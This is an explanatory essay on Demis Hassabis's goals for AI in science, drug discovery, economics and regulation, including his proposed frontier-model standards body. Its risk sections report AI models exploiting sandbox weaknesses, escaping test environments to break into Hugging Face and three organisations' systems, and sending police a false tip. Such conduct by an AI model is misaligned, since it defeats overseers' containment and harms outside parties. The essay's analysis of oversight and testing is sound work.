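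By mid-November 2026 the company had no drug in clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology that month, but gave no date for a first trial. In the United States a company must normally wait 30 days after filing an application before testing a new drug in people. If Isomorphic plans to start there and had not filed by the beginning of December, it will probably miss its second deadline too. A delay of a year or so is ordinary in drug development and is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work, but it shows that software has not yet made the early stages quick, even at the company best placed to use it.

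Isomorphic has shown that it can better predict how molecules bind to proteins. In February 2026 it published a technical report on its drug design engine, IsoDDE. In the hardest test, which used molecular structures unlike anything in the training data, IsoDDE correctly placed a small drug-like molecule on its protein about half the time. AlphaFold 3 did so about a quarter of the time, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar structures. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and it can find "cryptic" pockets, binding sites that stay hidden when a protein is on its own. These are the company's own results on computer benchmarks. The predictions should help chemists choose which molecules to make, but even a molecule that binds perfectly may not treat a disease, because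 its target protein may turn out not to matter.

Investors don't seem worried. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November, the two largest biotechnology funding rounds that year (Jensen, 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*). It also signed a cancer research partnership with the drug company MSD in November (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). Hassabis told Fortune in February that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and planned to have hundreds eventually.

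### Rentosertib, a drug further along

A smaller rival, Insilico Medicine, has got much further. Its drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the results of a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people.

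Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

Insilico's timetable looks a lot like the worked example. The company started the project in 2019 and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months, saving perhaps three years on design. If regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, the process will still have taken ten or eleven years, about the average Hassabis gives for an ordinary drug.

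Rentosertib may not be the first AI drug to reach the market. The FDA is due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

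### AlphaFold, new materials and fusion

Outside drug development, AlphaFold has had time to make a measurable difference. Google DeepMind's review *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. The group found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Some of that gap may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools first.

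Individual discoveries are easier to judge. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It identified Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to this process. When the team removed its gene from zebrafish and mice, the males were infertile. Hassabis wants science to work this way, with computers narrowing the search and laboratories checking the results.

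In materials science, verification has fallen far behind prediction. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to make. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. A list of stable crystals helps chemists, but turning one into a better battery would take much more work.

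Degrave and colleagues, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), trained an AI controller in a simulator and then let it run the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. It held the superheated gas in several shapes, including two separate blobs at once. But that reactor runs for only a few seconds at a time and was never meant to produce power. Besides plasma control, a fusion power plant still needs walls that survive years of bombardment, a supply of fuel, and a design cheap enough to compete with solar panels.

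### Who gets the gains

Hassabis told Manyika that the benefit he most wants is better health, especially cures for diseases that most affect poorer parts of the world. AlphaFold's free database suits that aim, but IsoDDE is proprietary, and the investors who put billions into Isomorphic will want a return. Isomorphic's main programmes are in cancer, immunology and heart disease, which have many paying customers. Hassabis argues that commercial success pays for free tools like AlphaFold. That is true, but it leaves the company to decide how much of the benefit reaches poor countries.

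Hassabis is fairly relaxed about jobs. He told WIRED that new technology generally creates new jobs that are "actually better", and that AI tools will make workers "a little bit superhuman". He thinks people won't want robot nurses, because empathy is part of the care. Burleigh contrasted this with a warning from Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could automate half of entry-level jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The historical pattern supports Hassabis, but it comes from machines that could do only some of what people do. An AGI as he defines it could also do the mental part of the new jobs, leaving people with work that needs a body or work where customers insist on a human.

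He seems more troubled by what people would do with themselves. At *The Day After AGI*, a panel in Davos in January 2026, he suggested that sharing out the wealth might be easier than replacing the meaning and purpose people get from their jobs. He was still hopeful, noting that people already put great effort into art and extreme sports for reasons other than money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will come quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electric motors. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around the new motors.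 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Hassabis could answer that an AGI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign a factory. That ability should speed up changes held back mainly by a lack of good plans. It helps less where the delay comes from training staff, changing laws or waiting for patients to recover, and drug trials involve many such delays.

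So far the economic figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centres goes on imports. Nearly all of the GDP gain comes from AI spending and rising share prices, not from workers getting more done, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". These are effects of today's AI, so they can't refute a forecast about AGI. But Furman published his estimates eleven days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, so AI can evidently become extraordinarily capable at some things well before it makes most people noticeably richer.

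## The risks he names and the rules he asks for

DeepMind's plan is only worth following if humanity can get through the transition to AGI safely, and Hassabis doesn't take that for granted. He repeatedly warns that people or states could use AI to do harm, and that AI systems could act on their own in ways their makers didn't intend.

Misuse is hard to prevent because the same ability can often be used for good or harm. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on AI drug design, demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their software normally marked down molecules that looked toxic. When they made it reward toxicity as an experiment, it produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and some new ones that it predicted would be even deadlier. Nobody made any of the molecules, which would have required a laboratory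 and ingredients that are hard to buy. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis warned that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, biological and nuclear threats could come from models that anyone can download. No government could recall such models after people had downloaded them.

The other danger grows as AI systems become more autonomous. In an interview quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, he said that autonomy makes them more useful but also more likely to do "things that maybe we didn't intend". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI found in 2026. A model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but the model was running in a sandbox,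 a closed environment that should have kept it off the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the results. The model was completing its task, and nothing about the incident suggests that it wished to escape.

Hassabis thinks competition makes both dangers harder to manage. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described a commercial and geopolitical race in which AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that requires the tests may worry about falling behind another country.

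### How likely he thinks a catastrophe is

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 50% could have signed it sincerely.

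He has avoided giving a figure since. He told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a number would imply precision nobody has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". On the Davos panel in January 2026, he and Dario Amodei distanced themselves from "doomerism" while acknowledging that the risks were serious, according to Digital Watch's summary of *The Day After AGI*. In May he told his Stanford audience that the public was "right to be concerned" and that the next decade left "little margin for error", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

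In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that he was confident people could solve the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time and space, and "we aren't doing that". His optimism therefore depends on somebody changing course, which makes the remedies he proposes important.

### From calls for caution to a standards body

In January 2023 he told Time magazine that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". That October he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Later, he said, the world could perhaps add a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

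By February 2025 he sounded less hopeful. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules had to be international or nations would compete, but countries seemed to be cooperating less. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. A year later, in Delhi, he asked for urgent research and "smart regulation" of "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

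The July 2026 essay was much more specific, and it started with one country. The previous month the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call". He proposed a standards body along the lines of FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers with industry money and under government supervision. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. A new model would go through these steps:

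1. The body decides whether the model counts as "frontier-class", using thresholds on a set of benchmarks that it updates regularly. Country of origin makes no difference, nor does whether the model is open or closed. Models below the thresholds are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help where national security is involved.
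4. At first all this is voluntary. Once the tests have proved themselves, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If things got serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

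"Up to 30 days" is a weak requirement, since a developer could comply by handing over a model the day before launch. (Kahn gives the period as "at least" 30 days, which would be much stronger.) If the thresholds that define a frontier model rise with the state of the art, a model that was dangerous last year may also fall below them this year and become exempt. That would leave out the cheap, downloadable models that Hassabis expects to be a threat by 2028. The body could avoid this by tying some thresholds to dangerous abilities rather than to the state of the art.

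### What critics made of it

The proposal won support from people who rarely agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

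FINRA is not an encouraging model. It gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but a consulting firm's analysis cited by Kahn found that it labelled none in the first year, when at least 13 qualified in the consultants' view. An AI body that depends on a handful of companies for its money and much of its expertise could easily fail in the same way.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign developers would submit to American approval when the only incentive is access to the US market. That incentive is real, because many countries already rely on American drug approvals in much the same way. But it gives a government no reason to seek approval for a model it builds for its own army.

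*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* raises a more damaging objection, that much of the danger comes from models companies use internally before any release. The commentary also questions whether the body could verify or enforce a slowdown. Government backing would matter a great deal for a slowdown, because American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to hold back products.

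That backing has not come. Hassabis had wanted the body running before the end of 2026, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies plan to set up a body themselves, without government oversight, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. As of late September, nobody had said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

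### The Dublin warning and the incidents behind it

On 14 October 2026 Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that recent hacking by AI agents was a set of "early warning shots" (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, 2026). He said the incidents were minor because the systems were still weak, but that they "could be" major within the next couple of years if companies and governments didn't do more to secure the systems. Some headlines left out that condition. He wanted the industry to borrow safety practices from biology and nuclear power, and said an international body would eventually be needed, with a certification process "proportionate with the risks". InternetUA reported that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for such limits.

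*谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026) describes the incidents Hassabis had in mind. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they accessed a limited amount of private data. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In October Anthropic reported that Claude, while being tested on random web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, which a spam filter caught.

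These cases support Hassabis's description. The harm was small, the companies admitted the incidents, and the failures were of the kind he had warned about. The cases are less reassuring about whether the transition will be safe. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by going back through old records, so nobody had stopped them at the time. A more capable system could do a lot of damage before anyone checked the records. All of these incidents also happened during testing, so a standards body that first saw the models 30 days before release might have been too late to prevent any of them.

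### Whether his positions fit together

Hassabis wants rules quickly, but he told the Wall Street Journal that the wrong regulation is worse than none. He would like the industry to slow down, although he helps run one of its fast-moving companies.

All of this can be read as consistent if only a few abilities are truly dangerous, nobody can list them all in advance, and one laboratory slowing down alone would achieve little. In that case, he should want tests that experts can rewrite every few months and that bind all competitors at once, and he should start in the country where most of the leading laboratories are. On this reading, a "wrong" rule is one that the technology outgrows. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but a dangerous model may one day need far fewer. His remark at Davos that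 a slightly slower pace would be good but would require coordination also fits this reading.

His timetable for regulation doesn't fit his AGI forecast so well. In May 2026 he expected AGI around 2030, yet The Stanford Daily reported that he wanted more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years, or by 2031 to 2036. He may have meant that the work should start at once, but he has set no deadlines for moving from the voluntary stage he proposes to a mandatory one and then an international one. He has since shortened his forecast to two to three years. His remark about wrong regulation also doesn't account for the fact that legislators can repeal a clumsy law but nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

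### Google's own conduct

Google has done much of what Hassabis asks of others. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can substantially help a poorly resourced group that wants to cause mass casualties. Google tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level, and the framework calls for stronger security and limits on use when a model reaches one. The system is serious, but Google writes the levels, judges the results and can revise both.

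*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-wrote, covers the research side. It proposes two lines of defence against systems that pursue the wrong aims. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people check work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, in case the training has failed. The paper sets aside what it calls structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and organisations, with no single one at fault. The race is a risk of that kind, so this research agenda would not deal with it even if it succeeded.

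Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later, with little detail at first. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. In his essay, Hassabis urges every frontier laboratory to publish safety documentation, and the episode is a decent argument for setting a deadline, though the complaint doesn't show that the model was unsafe.

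In February 2025, Google also dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change in a company blog post, arguing that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Even if they were right, competition had weakened a safety commitment at Google while Hassabis, its AI chief, was warning about that risk.

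### The charge that he speeds up the danger

Critics say that Hassabis is hastening the dangers he warns about. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the July proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry bent on racing, Kahn reported. The industry's history gives the criticism some support, because attempts to put a more careful developer in the lead have added competitors. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he worried that Google would control very powerful AI, and people who left OpenAI over safety concerns later founded Anthropic.

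Hassabis replies that careful developers should be at the front. He argues that others will build AGI anyway, and that the leaders can study the most capable systems, set an example and get governments to listen. This argument is stronger now than in 2010. Few people were working on AGI then, so DeepMind probably brought it closer. Today several well-funded companies are at a similar stage, so Google's withdrawal might not delay it much.

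The reply would gain support if Google put safety ahead of profit, for instance by delaying a profitable model that failed a safety test or by backing binding rules that hurt its own business, or if rivals adopted its safeguards. It would lose support if Google weakened its commitments whenever a competitor got ahead. It would also lose support if Google fell behind, because a company racing to catch up adds to the pressure without having much influence over the leaders. Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because of trouble with the model's coding, so that delay does not show it putting safety first.
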